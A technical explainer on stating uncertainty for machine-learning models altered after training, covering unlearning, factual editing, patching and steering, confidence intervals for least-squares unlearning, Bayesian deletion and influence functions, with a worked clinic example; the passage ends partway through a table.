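# Uncertainty Quantification for Edited and Unlearned Models

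## Kinds of edit and kinds of confidence statement

Uncertainty quantification is the practice of stating how far an estimate or prediction may be from the truth. A machine-learning model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted until the model's outputs fit its training data. Statisticians have long had ways to estimate how reliable such fitted numbers are. But developers also change models after training. They remove the influence of a customer's records, correct a fact, repair a fault or shift the model's behaviour, usually because retraining from scratch costs too much or the original data are gone. Most methods for doing this return one changed model with no estimate of its reliability. Such a change is a point edit, by analogy with the statistician's point estimate, which is a single best guess with no margin of error.

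Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, observe that researchers working on data removal mostly try to approximate the point estimates of a retrained model and often overlook the uncertainty in the result. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in statistics, similarly notes that theory has concentrated on small models with well-behaved losses and that the accuracy of most removal methods remains poorly understood.

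### Four kinds of edit

Unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who leaves a machine-learning service and asks the provider to delete her data. Erasing her rows from the database is not enough, because the model has already learned from them. Her records are the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the remaining data. An unlearning algorithm returns new parameters, which should match those of a retrained model, one trained from scratch on only the remaining data.

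Factual editing changes a single fact stored in a language model. For example, GPT-2 XL places the Space Needle in Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that can make such a model answer "Paris" instead. ROME computes a small correction to one weight matrix in a middle layer and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. The correction is chosen to store the new association while disturbing the layer's other associations as little as possible.

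Patching repairs a known fault. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) starts from a 727,626-parameter image classifier that labelled a photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence. Its algorithm takes a list of inputs and the output each should have, then makes the smallest change to a single layer that provably produces those outputs. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), a language model repaired small networks that screen radiotherapy planning requests, and the median repair changed only 3 of 433 parameters.

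Steering changes a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading text, and leaves its parameters unchanged. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one from the other, and added the scaled difference to the activations for a new prompt. A vector built the same way from text about weddings made the model write about weddings whatever the user had written. Other researchers average the difference over many pairs of prompts, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). The method produces a steering vector, and anyone using it must also choose its strength and the layer and text position at which to add it.

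### The statistical terms, on a model with one parameter

In an invented example, a clinic predicts every patient's waiting time with one number, θ, the model's only parameter. The loss, which measures how badly the model fits, is the sum of squared differences between θ and the recorded waits. Training means finding the θ with the smallest loss, which is the average of the recorded waits. The clinic has 100 records averaging 52 minutes, so θ is 52. Ten of the records, averaging 70 minutes, must now be removed. The other 90 average 50 minutes, so a model retrained on them would predict 50.

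The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as θ moves. On the 90 remaining records, at θ = 52, the gradient is 2 × 90 × (52 − 50) = 360. It is positive, so a lower θ would fit those records better. The curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes, here 2 × 90 = 180. In a model with many parameters, the gradient is a list and the curvature is a square table, called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 433 parameters has a Hessian of 187,489 entries, and a large language model's Hessian is too large to store in full.

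A Newton step divides the slope by the curvature and subtracts the result from θ, giving 52 − 360/180 = 50. This is exactly the retrained value for this loss, but for most losses the step only comes close. Suppose the clinic had kept only the curvature from the original training on all 100 records, which is 200. The step would then give 52 − 360/200 = 50.2. This is a point edit, which gives a value without indicating how close it is to the retrained one.

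The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target over repeated samples. If individual waits have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the average of 90 waits has a standard error of 12/√90, about 1.26 minutes. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 47.5 to 52.5 around the retrained value. The 95% is a property of the procedure, meaning that if the clinic repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. This rate is called coverage, and actual coverage can fall well below the stated rate when the interval's assumptions fail.

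Calibration concerns whether a model's own stated probabilities match how often it is right. A calibrated classifier still mislabels 1 in 100 of the images it labels with 99% confidence, so the squirrel alone doesn't show that the network is miscalibrated. The collection of difficult photographs it came from provides stronger evidence. The network classified 18% of them correctly, and a classifier calibrated on that collection would have reported an average confidence of 18%.

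### Where the error comes from

Call the parameter that would fit best if the clinic had unlimited data the true parameter. The distance between it and the edited parameter splits in two:

edited − true = (edited − retrained) + (retrained − true)

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from using a shortcut instead of retraining. The second is the sampling error, which comes from having finitely many records and would be just as large after a full retraining. If the true average wait is 49 minutes, the clinic's edit is off by 1.2 minutes, of which 0.2 is approximation error and 1.0 is sampling error.

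More computation can reduce the approximation error, but only more data can reduce the sampling error. The usual standard error measures only sampling error, so a given approximation error reduces an interval's coverage more when the data are plentiful. With 90 remaining records, an interval centred on 50.2 still has very nearly 95% coverage, because a shift of 0.2 is small beside a standard error of 1.26. If the clinic had a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, the standard error would drop to 0.126 while the shortcut would still miss by 0.2, and the coverage of the nominal 95% interval would fall to about 65%.

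For regression models Xie and colleagues prove a bound with exactly these two parts. With p parameters and N remaining records, and up to constant factors, the edited estimate lies within

√(p/N) + ω δ √(p/n)

of the true parameter. The first term is what retraining would cost anyway. In the second, ω is the share of the data that the clinic, say, wants to forget, δ is the distance between the parameters that best fit the forget set and those that best fit the remaining data, and n is the number of remaining records still available to whoever makes the edit. Forgetting a lot of very unusual data with few records to hand is expensive. Forgetting a little ordinary data costs almost nothing beyond the sampling error.

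The phrase "true parameter" loses much of its meaning in a neural network, because very different weights can compute the same outputs. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) also makes this point. The decomposition still works when applied to an output instead, such as the probability of a correct answer to a given question.

Neural networks also bring training randomness. Two models trained on the same remaining data differ, because the starting weights and the order of the data differ, and so the retrained model is really a whole spread of possible models. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, worked out what this does to published scores. Suppose a researcher trains I models and runs the unlearning step J times on each. The variance of the average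 score is

(1/I) × (training variance + unlearning variance / J)

Researchers often train one model and repeat the unlearning step several times, which shrinks only the second term. This is useless for a deterministic method, because every repeat gives the same result. SSD, one such method, showed no spread across repeats from a given trained model, but across 75 training runs its accuracy on the forgotten images had an average variance of 455, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Differences between runs can also grow during the edit. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), 95% intervals across four seeds on a small language model were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened.

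Language models also add randomness when they generate text. Most systems sample each word, so the same prompt can yield a leak on one try and a refusal on the next. A different list of test prompts would also have given a different score. It is easy to mislabel one of these sources of variation as another. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) trained each method once, resampled the test prompts to get intervals, and avoided describing the result as variation across training seeds. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) clearly describes the opposite design, with three runs that differed in initialisation and data order while every setting for generating and scoring text was held fixed.

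Nusrat and Nusrat are similarly careful about what their interval covers. Their language model found the planted fault in 16 of 18 flawed networks, for a 95% interval of 67% to 97%. But the networks came in groups of three that shared a training recipe, so the intervals "describe networks and not kinds of flaw" and do not cover a new kind of flaw. Their study also shows that a condition held fixed without much thought, in this case numerical precision, can matter more than anything in the interval. Some repairs that worked perfectly contained very large weights. When they ran those networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way of saving time, most of the networks sent every request to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist.

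### Five statements about an edited model

Someone who wants to rely on an edited model could ask for any of five kinds of confidence statement. These differ in what varies, what stays fixed and what data they require.

| Statement | What is random | What is held fixed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for a parameter | The draw of the remaining data | The form of the model and the editing method | The edited model and labelled records from the remaining data |
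| Bound on the distance to the retrained model | Nothing in a worst-case bound; otherwise the data or the training run | The forget set and the training recipe | The forget set and the curvature on the remaining data, or actual retrained models |
| Indistinguishability from the retrained model | Only the chance steps inside training and unlearning | Both data sets | No test data, but a proof and its assumptions |
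| Bound on a behaviour's frequency | The draw of prompts and the generated text | The edited model, the generation settings and the rule for judging replies | Fresh prompts from the population of interest |
| Calibrated predictions | The calibration examples and the next case | The edited model | Labelled examples that played no part in training or editing |

An interval for a parameter is useful when the parameter has a clear interpretation, such as the effect of a drug dose in a regression. It would be of little use for a single weight deep inside a language model.

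A bound on the distance to the retrained model has the form "the two sets of parameters differ by at most 0.01". Wang and colleagues list common measures of this distance, including the straight-line distance between parameters and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Measuring the distance directly requires retraining, which the edit was meant to avoid, so a useful bound has to come from theory.

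An edited model is indistinguishable from a retrained one if any feature an observer might check is almost equally likely to appear after either procedure. Certified unlearning is removal with a proven limit on how much these two probabilities can differ. A number ε caps their ratio, and a small δ allows for rare exceptions.

A bound on a behaviour's frequency is worded like a safety test result, such as "with 95% confidence, the model reveals the deleted address in at most 1% of replies to questions of this type". About 300 independent trials without a leak would support that statement. It applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, so an attacker who writes other kinds of prompts may extract the address more often.

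Calibrated predictions can be prediction sets or probabilities that match frequencies. A prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Alkhatib and colleagues explain that this rate is an average over both the random calibration examples and the next case. It holds whenever the next case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, but it is not guaranteed within every subgroup, such as people whose data resemble the forget set.

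### Why one statement does not give another

Suppose Alice's provider retrains the model from scratch without her records. The approximation error is zero, and indistinguishability holds perfectly. But Alice's brother also used the service, and several of his messages, which are still in the training data, mention her new address. The retrained model may well give that address when asked where Alice lives. The strongest possible statement about removal can therefore be true even when a modest statement about behaviour is false. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that even after exact deletion, information about the deleted item can sometimes be inferred from other data.

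Closeness of parameters is weaker still. Alkhatib and colleagues use a model with two parameters whose output is a × b × x. When a = 1,000, b = 0.001 and x = 1, the output is 1, and increasing b by 0.001 doubles it. We can infer little about a model's behaviour from a bound on parameter distance unless we also bound how sharply the outputs respond to the parameters.

They then overreach by arguing that even certified indistinguishability gives no guarantee about outputs. Under the definition they quote, the limit applies to anything an observer can compute from the model, including the chance of a leak. If retrained models leak in 1% of replies and ε is 0.1, the edited model leaks in at most about 1.1%, plus δ. But this guarantee is relative to retrained models, so it is only as informative as one's knowledge of how they behave, and the provider has usually not trained any.

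Passing the behavioural test also doesn't imply that the data's influence has been removed. A filter that blocks every reply containing Alice's address would pass the test while her records still shaped the model as before. Alkhatib and colleagues would accept this, and say they prefer a model certified not to reveal private information to one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. That preference is reasonable if the worry is exposure, but someone who objects to a company continuing to profit from their data wants a different confidence statement.

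### The target depends on the purpose

Xie and colleagues distinguish two purposes of unlearning. When the purpose is privacy or copyright, the result should be indistinguishable from a model trained only on the remaining data. When the purpose is to correct bias caused by errors, outliers or harmful material in the forget set, the result should be close to the true parameter of the remaining population, and traces of the forget set may remain. Their intervals are meant for bias correction and give no privacy guarantee.

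The clinic example shows how much these targets differ. If the ten deleted records came from a faulty clock, the aim is to estimate the true average of 49, and the approximation error of 0.2 minutes is so small compared with the standard error of 1.26 that improving the edit further would be wasted effort. Suppose instead that the ten patients had asked for deletion. An observer who knows the other 90 records and the clinic's formula can work backwards from 50.2 to the deleted patients' exact average wait, 70 minutes. A retrained model would have revealed nothing about that average, so it would have been perfect for privacy even though its estimate is a full minute from the truth. For this reason, certified methods typically add random noise, which bias correction does not need.

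Factual edits have no such obvious reference. To retrain a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, researchers would need training data from a world where that is true, and nobody has such data. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines success as changing the answer on the chosen fact and leaving all other knowledge as it was. Read literally, this definition forbids the edited model from also placing the Space Needle in France. Researchers therefore usually test answers directly. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the standard tests as reliability (the model gives the new answer), generalisation (it does so when the question is reworded) and locality (its answers to unrelated questions stay the same).

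Even then the right answer can be unclear. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what a model should believe after learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, or both Canadian, and no agreed theory settles the probabilities. They created a setting with a correct answer by training a language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts and fitting an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same sentences. Such a reasoner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the reasoner's. Commercial language models have no ideal reasoner for comparison, so "the error of the edit" has no single meaning until someone chooses the questions and the acceptable answers.

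The reference for a patch is its specification, which is usually partial, so many patches can satisfy it. The method in *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which repairs language models that write code, chooses the patch with the smallest weighted change, limiting changes to neurons that are active on unrelated prompts. This rule is sensible, but it does not ensure that the chosen patch is correct on inputs outside the specification.

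Steering is further still from a retrained reference, since it aims to shift behaviour and leaves the parameters unchanged. A steering vector is an average over a finite sample of prompt pairs, so it can be treated as an estimate and given a standard error. But a precisely estimated vector may still do the wrong thing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes vectors that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Using more prompt pairs would make the estimate more precise without changing what the vector does to those prompts.

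## Confidence intervals for a regression model after data removal

Unlearning Least Squares (ULS), a method from Xie and colleagues, edits a linear regression model and produces an ordinary confidence interval for the result without retraining. It is meant for bias correction, so it adds no privacy noise.

### From the old estimate to the new one

ULS needs the old estimate, the forget set and a random subsample of the remaining data. It uses a subsample because the editor often cannot access or process all the remaining data. As before, N is the number of remaining rows and n is the number available to the editor, which here is the size of the subsample.

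The derivation starts from the fact that training ends where the gradient of the loss is zero. The gradient over all the data is the sum of a part from the remaining rows, G_r, and a part from the forget set, G_f. Retraining would end where G_r alone is zero. So

G_r(old) + G_f(old) = 0

G_r(retrained) = 0

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

G_r(retrained) − G_r(old) = G_f(old)

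Anyone with the old estimate and the forget set can compute the right-hand side. The left-hand side involves every remaining row, so ULS replaces G_r with the gradient over the subsample, scaled up by N/n, and solves for the retrained estimate. With squared loss the solution is

new = old − (n/N) (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_fᵀ (y_f − X_f · old)

Here X holds the subsample's inputs, one row per record, and X_f and y_f hold the forget set's inputs and outcomes. The last bracket contains the old model's errors on the forget set. Multiplying them by X_fᵀ gives the gradient of the loss on the forget set, up to a constant factor, and the inverse matrix converts that gradient into a change in the parameters. This is a Newton step with curvature estimated from the subsample, and it is closely related to the influence function.

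In the clinic example, the old estimate of 52 minutes is too low for the ten forgotten records by 18 minutes each, or 180 in total. Every record has the same input, the number 1, so the formula reduces to 52 − 180/90 = 50. This is exactly the retrained value, whichever records are in the subsample. With real inputs the subsample's curvature differs a little from that of the full remaining data, and the approximation error is

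new − retrained = S_n⁻¹ (S_N − S_n) (retrained − old)

where S_N is the average of xxᵀ over all remaining rows and S_n is the same average over the subsample. In words, the error is the relative error in the curvature multiplied by the distance that retraining would have moved the estimate. If the forget set hardly affected the old model, even a poor subsample will do.

The formula for the new estimate does not use the subsample's outcomes. They contribute the same term to the gradient at both the old and new estimates, so they cancel when ULS subtracts one gradient from the other. The same happens with the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes. A hospital could therefore supply the characteristics of a sample of patients, without their outcomes, and still get the new estimate.

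### How small the error can be

The expression above explains the error bound √(p/N) + ωδ√(p/n). With p parameters, n rows determine the curvature to within about √(p/n). Retraining moves the estimate by about ωδ, where ω is the share of the data forgotten and δ is its discrepancy from the rest. The product of these two quantities is the bound's second term, which is the error added by not retraining.

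Xie and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general. For any method that uses the same three inputs, there is a regression problem on which the error has a fixed chance of being at least a constant multiple of the bound. The theorem requires that the forget set is at most half the data and that ωδ is at most 1. The old estimate combines the parameters that fit the remaining data with those that fit the forget set, in proportions that depend on the curvature of each. To separate them, the editor must know the remaining data's curvature, which can only be approximated from the subsample. Because the constants are unspecified, an editor can use the bound to determine how the error scales but not how large it is in a given case.

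If ωδ is well above 1, the old estimate is so contaminated that fitting a new regression to the subsample alone works better. A variant called ULS+ handles this by also rewarding a good fit to the subsample, which requires the outcomes and a tuning parameter. Xie and colleagues also analyze GradDiff, a popular heuristic for language models that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on a sample of retained data. In linear regression, their bound for a well-tuned GradDiff only matches the rate for fitting the subsample alone, and the two methods had almost the same error in their simulations.

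### Two sources of noise

The interval covers one coefficient, or any other fixed weighted sum of the parameters. Let v be the list of weights, so that for a single coefficient v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Each remaining row contributes two noise terms:

a = vᵀΣ⁻¹x · ε

b = vᵀΣ⁻¹(xxᵀ − Σ)(θ_r − θ_p)

Here, Σ is the average of xxᵀ in the remaining population, and ε is the difference between the row's outcome and its best linear prediction. The parameters θ_r fit the remaining population best, and θ_p fit the original mixture best. The term a is ordinary outcome noise, which a retrained model would also have. The term b comes from estimating curvature with a subsample, and it grows with the shift that the forget set caused.

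The published variance estimate is long, but it multiplies out to

V = (1/N) × (average of a²) + (1/n − 1/N) × (average of b²)

with both averages taken over the subsample and estimates substituted for the unknown quantities. The second part vanishes when the subsample includes every remaining row. The 95% interval is the new estimate plus or minus 1.96√V. (The quantile's subscript in the published formula is a misprint, and the sentence after it gives the usual one.)

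To compute a, the editor needs the errors ε, and therefore the outcomes of the subsampled rows. The forget set has outcomes, but the editor is removing it because it may be unlike the rest, so it is a poor basis for estimating the noise in the remaining data. In the clinic example, every input is the same, so b is zero, and √V is the usual 12/√90, or 1.26 minutes.

### A simulated case

Xie and colleagues tested the interval on artificial data with 20,000 remaining rows, 1,000 forgotten rows and 50 parameters. The inputs of the remaining rows were independent with variance 1, and so was the outcome noise. The forgotten rows had correlated inputs and followed a different regression, with parameters at a distance of 2 from those of the remaining rows. The subsample had 4,000 rows.

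The forget set is under 5% of the data, so one might expect it to have shifted the old estimate by about 0.048 × 2, or 0.095. The correlated inputs nearly double its pull in the relevant direction, and the actual shift is about 0.17. For a single coefficient, the variance then works out as follows:

- Outcome noise contributes 1/20,000, which is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.
- The variance of b is about 0.17², or 0.029, plus a small correction. Multiplying by (1/4,000 − 1/20,000) gives about 0.6 × 10⁻⁵.

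The total is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. Its square root, 0.0075, matches the average that Xie and colleagues report over 1,000 simulated data sets. A regression on the 4,000 subsampled rows alone has a standard deviation of 0.0159, so its intervals are more than twice as wide. ULS is about as precise here as a new regression on 17,900 rows, although the editor has access to only 4,000 of the remaining rows.

| Forgotten rows | Subsample | ULS coverage | ULS standard deviation | Coverage, subsample alone | Standard deviation, subsample alone |
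|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 93.5% | 0.0081 | 94.5% | 0.0226 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 95.7% | 0.0075 | 95.2% | 0.0159 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 96.0% | 0.0073 | 94.2% | 0.0130 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 95.4% | 0.0099 | 96.3% | 0.0226 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 95.0% | 0.0084 | 94.7% | 0.0159 |

Coverage fell to 93.5% with the smallest subsample, which Xie and colleagues describe as slight under-coverage. The drop may be due to chance. If the true rate is 95%, the standard error over 1,000 repetitions is about 0.7 percentage points, so 93.5% is only about two standard errors low, and they tried 14 settings. With 2,000 forgotten rows, the same subsample size gave 95.4%.

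Leaving out the second noise term would have little effect in the main case, where coverage would be about 94%. But with 2,000 forgotten rows and a subsample of 2,000, the term contributes nearly half the variance, and leaving it out would reduce coverage to about 84%. Using the standard error of a retrained model for the edited estimate is therefore unsafe when the forget set is influential and the subsample is small.

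### Testing the assumptions

The proof that the interval works assumes that p², the square of the number of parameters, is much smaller than both the subsample size and the number of forgotten rows. The simulation breaks this condition, with a p² of 2,500 and 1,000 forgotten rows, but coverage was still fine, as it was with 100 parameters. The condition is therefore probably stricter than necessary, although the simulated inputs were Gaussian, which is about as favourable as data can be. Read literally, the condition also rules out removing one person's record. In that case, the shift and the second noise term are usually both tiny.

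Xie and colleagues also tested ULS on Yelp reviews, predicting star ratings from how often each of 1,500 words appeared. Here p² is over two million, while the smallest subsample had about 12,900 reviews. They report only prediction errors, and these were close to those of a retrained model. Retraining took 0.44 seconds and ULS took 0.25, so the advantage of ULS was needing less data rather than saving time.

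The loss must also be smooth, because the method finds the new estimate by following gradients. Two popular techniques, quantile regression and the Lasso, have losses with corners where no gradient exists. The Lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and removing data can make a coefficient switch abruptly between zero and non-zero. Xie and colleagues leave both kinds of regression, along with deep networks, to future work.

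The assumption that the old estimate exactly minimises the loss is the one most likely to fail unnoticed. Suppose the clinic had stopped training early, at 53 minutes instead of 52. The forget set's errors would then total 170, and ULS would return 53 − 170/90 = 51.1 instead of 50. The 1-minute optimisation error would become a 1.1-minute error in the new estimate, and the standard error would not reflect it. Training for many neural networks stops well short of a minimum. An editor who has the subsample's outcomes can check for this by testing whether the forget set's gradient and the scaled-up subsample gradient roughly cancel at the old estimate, as they should at a minimum.

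Xie and colleagues suggest applying ULS to a neural network by treating the network's internal features as the inputs to a regression. The resulting interval describes only the uncertainty in the final layer, because it takes those features as given even though the network learned them partly from the forget set.

### Which population does the interval describe?

Xie and colleagues' medical example uses hospital records from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model predicts the logarithm of a patient's length of stay from 16 predictors. They treated stays of more than 38 days as outliers, which gave a forget set of 577 records and left 5,619 for training. They focus on the coefficient for having had at least one operation.

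| Share of remaining data in subsample | ULS, 95% interval | Subsample alone, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 ± 0.029 | 0.181 ± 0.078 |
| 20% | 0.163 ± 0.026 | 0.172 ± 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.159 ± 0.025 | 0.147 ± 0.044 |

The logarithms are base 10, so 0.158 means that stays with an operation were about 44% longer when the other predictors were equal. In the first row, the ULS interval runs from 35% to 54% longer, which is much narrower than the interval from the subsample alone, 27% to 82%. The ULS estimates also vary less from row to row.

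The forget set consists of patients who stayed longer than 38 days, so the interval describes the association only among shorter stays. A hospital planning its beds needs an interval for all patients, because it can't know at admission who will stay longer than 38 days. The coefficient is probably also too small for the full population. Suppose an operation lengthens every stay by half. A patient who would have stayed 30 days without surgery stays 45 days with it, so the 38-day rule removes her only if she has the operation. Removing patients like her shrinks the difference in length of stay between the remaining patients who had the operation and those who didn't.

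This would not matter if the long stays were recording errors. Xie and colleagues describe them as atypical or administratively irregular, but a genuine 60-day stay is information about the hospital. Their Yelp example is easier to interpret. They removed the shortest and longest tenths of the reviews, and users know a review's length before they predict its rating, so they can tell whether the edited model applies.

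The forget set also influenced the hospital model's design. Xie and colleagues chose the 16 predictors by running a Lasso on the full training data, including the long stays, and also calculated the 38-day threshold from the data. The interval treats both as fixed in advance. A true retraining would repeat these steps without the forgotten records and might select different predictors.

### Removing data from a Bayesian posterior

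A Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty with a probability distribution over the parameters. The analyst multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each possible parameter value, and rescales the product to get the posterior. Editing a posterior produces another distribution, so the result already includes a description of uncertainty.

Removal reverses the multiplication. If the records are independent once the parameters are known, then

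posterior without the forget set ∝ full posterior / likelihood of the forget set

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the division becomes subtraction. Precision is the inverse of variance, and each record adds a fixed amount of it, so removing records takes that amount away:

new precision = old precision − X_fᵀX_f / σ²

new precision × new mean = old precision × old mean − X_fᵀy_f / σ²

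With σ = 12 minutes and a flat prior, each of the clinic's records contributes a precision of 1/144. Removing ten of them lowers the precision from 100/144 to 90/144 and the mean from 52 to (100 × 52 − 10 × 70)/90 = 50. The standard deviation rises from 1.20 to 1.26 minutes because there is less data. The central 95% of the new posterior runs from 47.5 to 52.5, the same as the confidence interval after retraining.

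This calculation is exact and needs none of the remaining data, but it requires the full precision matrix and assumes that the true relationship is linear and the noise variance is known and constant. The ULS interval is safer in that it doesn't assume a linear relationship or constant noise variance.

Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, define a measure of the information lost or wrongly added during deletion. They prove that dividing out the likelihood is the only rule that minimises this measure, provided the result can be rescaled into a proper distribution. They then extend the rule to models trained on a loss that isn't a likelihood, where the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−w × loss) and w sets how strongly the data count. They require that deletion exactly undoes learning, and that removing two sets of records one after the other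 gives the same answer as removing both at once. Among rules of the form they consider, only multiplying the posterior by exp(w × loss on the forget set), with the same w as in training, meets both requirements. However, the width of such a posterior depends on w. In a linear model with a flat prior, doubling w halves the variance without any new data, so correct deletion does not by itself give an interval with 95% coverage.

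### When the posterior is only approximate

For most models beyond the Gaussian linear case, nobody can write down the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the Gaussians. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, adapted this technique to data removal. Their method searches the family for the distribution q that minimises

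(average log-likelihood of the forget set under q) + KL(q, full posterior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term lowers the fit to the forgotten data, and the second keeps q close to what the model had learned. If the full posterior is exact, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the divergence from the retrained posterior. They also prove that the divergence between two posteriors is at least as large as the divergence between the predictions they produce. So a small divergence between posteriors limits the change in outputs, unlike closeness of individual parameter values.

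In practice the full posterior is also approximate, and dividing it by an exact likelihood can give badly wrong results. Suppose the clinic's approximate posterior has the right mean, 52, but a standard deviation of 0.6 minutes instead of 1.2. Its precision is then four times too high, so the forgotten records get too little weight. The division gives a mean of 51.5 and a 95% range of 50.3 to 52.7, which excludes the retrained value of 50. If the standard deviation is instead too large, at 4 minutes, the precision before removal is 0.0625. Removing the ten records subtracts 0.069, which leaves a negative precision, and no distribution can have one.

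In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on 300 points from a noisy sine wave and then removed the middle 200, which should have widened the error bars over the gap. They compared variational inference with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best parameters using the local curvature. Both methods were very sensitive to a setting that controls how far the edited posterior may move. The Laplace approximation gave more sensible uncertainty, though its mean shifted less than the mean from variational inference. The variational error bars were too narrow even before the removal, and one setting produced a posterior that did not resemble the retrained one.

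Variational inference usually underestimates variance, and the approximation is worst at parameter values to which it assigns low probability. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest either skipping the division wherever the approximate posterior falls below a chosen fraction λ of its peak, or swapping the two distributions in the divergence, which favours too much variance over too little. The swapped version proved more robust. On a synthetic classification task with λ = 0, the original version reversed the model's predictions near the erased points, while the swapped version stayed close to the retrained model.

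Their tests on real data are less convincing. In one, they erased 10,000 of 60,000 clothing images at random from an image classifier, treating only 650 of its weights as uncertain. The swapped version then made the same prediction as the retrained model on 99.34% of test images, and the same prediction as the original model on 99.22%. Wherever it matched the original model it also matched the retrained one, so the original and retrained models agreed on at least 99.22% of the images. Random erasure from a large and repetitive data set changes so little that almost any method would do well on this test. In another test, they erased 100,000 of about two million flight records from a model with 50 uncertain quantities. The divergence from the retrained posterior fell from 4,344 with no unlearning to 455 with the swapped version at λ = 0. This is a big improvement, but the remaining gap is still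 wide, equivalent to moving each of 50 independent quantities by about four of its standard deviations. The edited posterior's error bars are therefore not a reliable substitute for those of a retrained model.

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, prove that, with high probability, the edited model's average loss on new cases is at most Nguyen and colleagues' objective divided by the number of forgotten records, plus a remainder. This helps to explain why minimising the objective need not ruin the model. The remainder contains a constant that depends on the unknown population, and they do not bound it, so the theorem cannot give a numerical bound for any particular edited model. They also point out that the original method requires a new optimisation for every deletion request. They propose training a single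 procedure to handle any request, but do not test it.

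## Using influence functions to estimate an edit and its variance

The ULS formula for linear regression belongs to a more general family of calculations based on influence functions. An influence function estimates, to first order, how a model's parameters change when one training record gets more or less weight. It works for any model trained to the minimum of a smooth loss and provides both a point edit and a standard error.

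### Deriving the edit from a weighted loss

Give each record i a weight wᵢ, and choose θ to minimise the weighted sum of the records' losses. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing a record sets its weight to 0. (The bootstrap uses random weights instead.) At the minimum, the weighted gradients cancel:

w₁g₁(θ) + w₂g₂(θ) + … = 0

Now raise the weight of record j by a tiny amount dw. This adds g_j dw to the left-hand side, so θ must move by some amount dθ to restore the balance. Moving θ changes the sum by H dθ, where H is the curvature added up over all the records. Therefore

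H dθ + g_j dw = 0

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ g_j

The last expression is the influence function of record j. Removing the record changes its weight by −1, and first-order effects add up, so for the whole forget set

edit ≈ H⁻¹ × (sum of g_j over the forget set)

For the clinic, this gives −360/200, or −1.8 minutes, the same edit as the earlier step that used the curvature from the original training. Multiplying an edit by the gradient of an output, such as the probability of an answer, estimates the change in that output.

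Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, point out that nearly all the computation goes into inverting H, which can take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. After that, each new set of weights requires only one matrix-vector multiplication. A provider with a small model could therefore invert H once and then estimate the effect of each deletion request with very little extra computation.

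### Getting the variance from the same quantities

The same influence values also measure the sampling error. To first order, each record in the sample shifts the estimate by its own influence. If the records are independent, so are the shifts, and their variances add. Summing the squared influence values over the remaining data therefore estimates the variance of the retrained parameters:

variance ≈ H⁻¹ × (sum of g gᵀ) × H⁻¹

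Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, because the squared gradients sit between two copies of the inverse curvature. It is also called the infinitesimal jackknife, after the jackknife, which measures variability by deleting one record at a time. The formula doesn't require the model to be correct or the noise to be equal for every record. The first noise term in the ULS interval was a squared influence value of this kind.

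*Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021) traces the formula to two approximations. The first treats the estimate as a sum of separate contributions from the records. The second replaces each record's influence in the unknown population with its influence in the sample. Both can fail for averages over many resampled models, such as random forests, where the result can be far from linear in the data. The formula also requires independent records, so if one patient contributed five, the editor should add up that patient's five gradients before squaring.

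After a removal, the edit and its variance need gradients from different records, evaluated at different parameters.

| Quantity | Records | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the edit | Forget set | Old |
| Curvature for the first-order edit | All the original data | Old |
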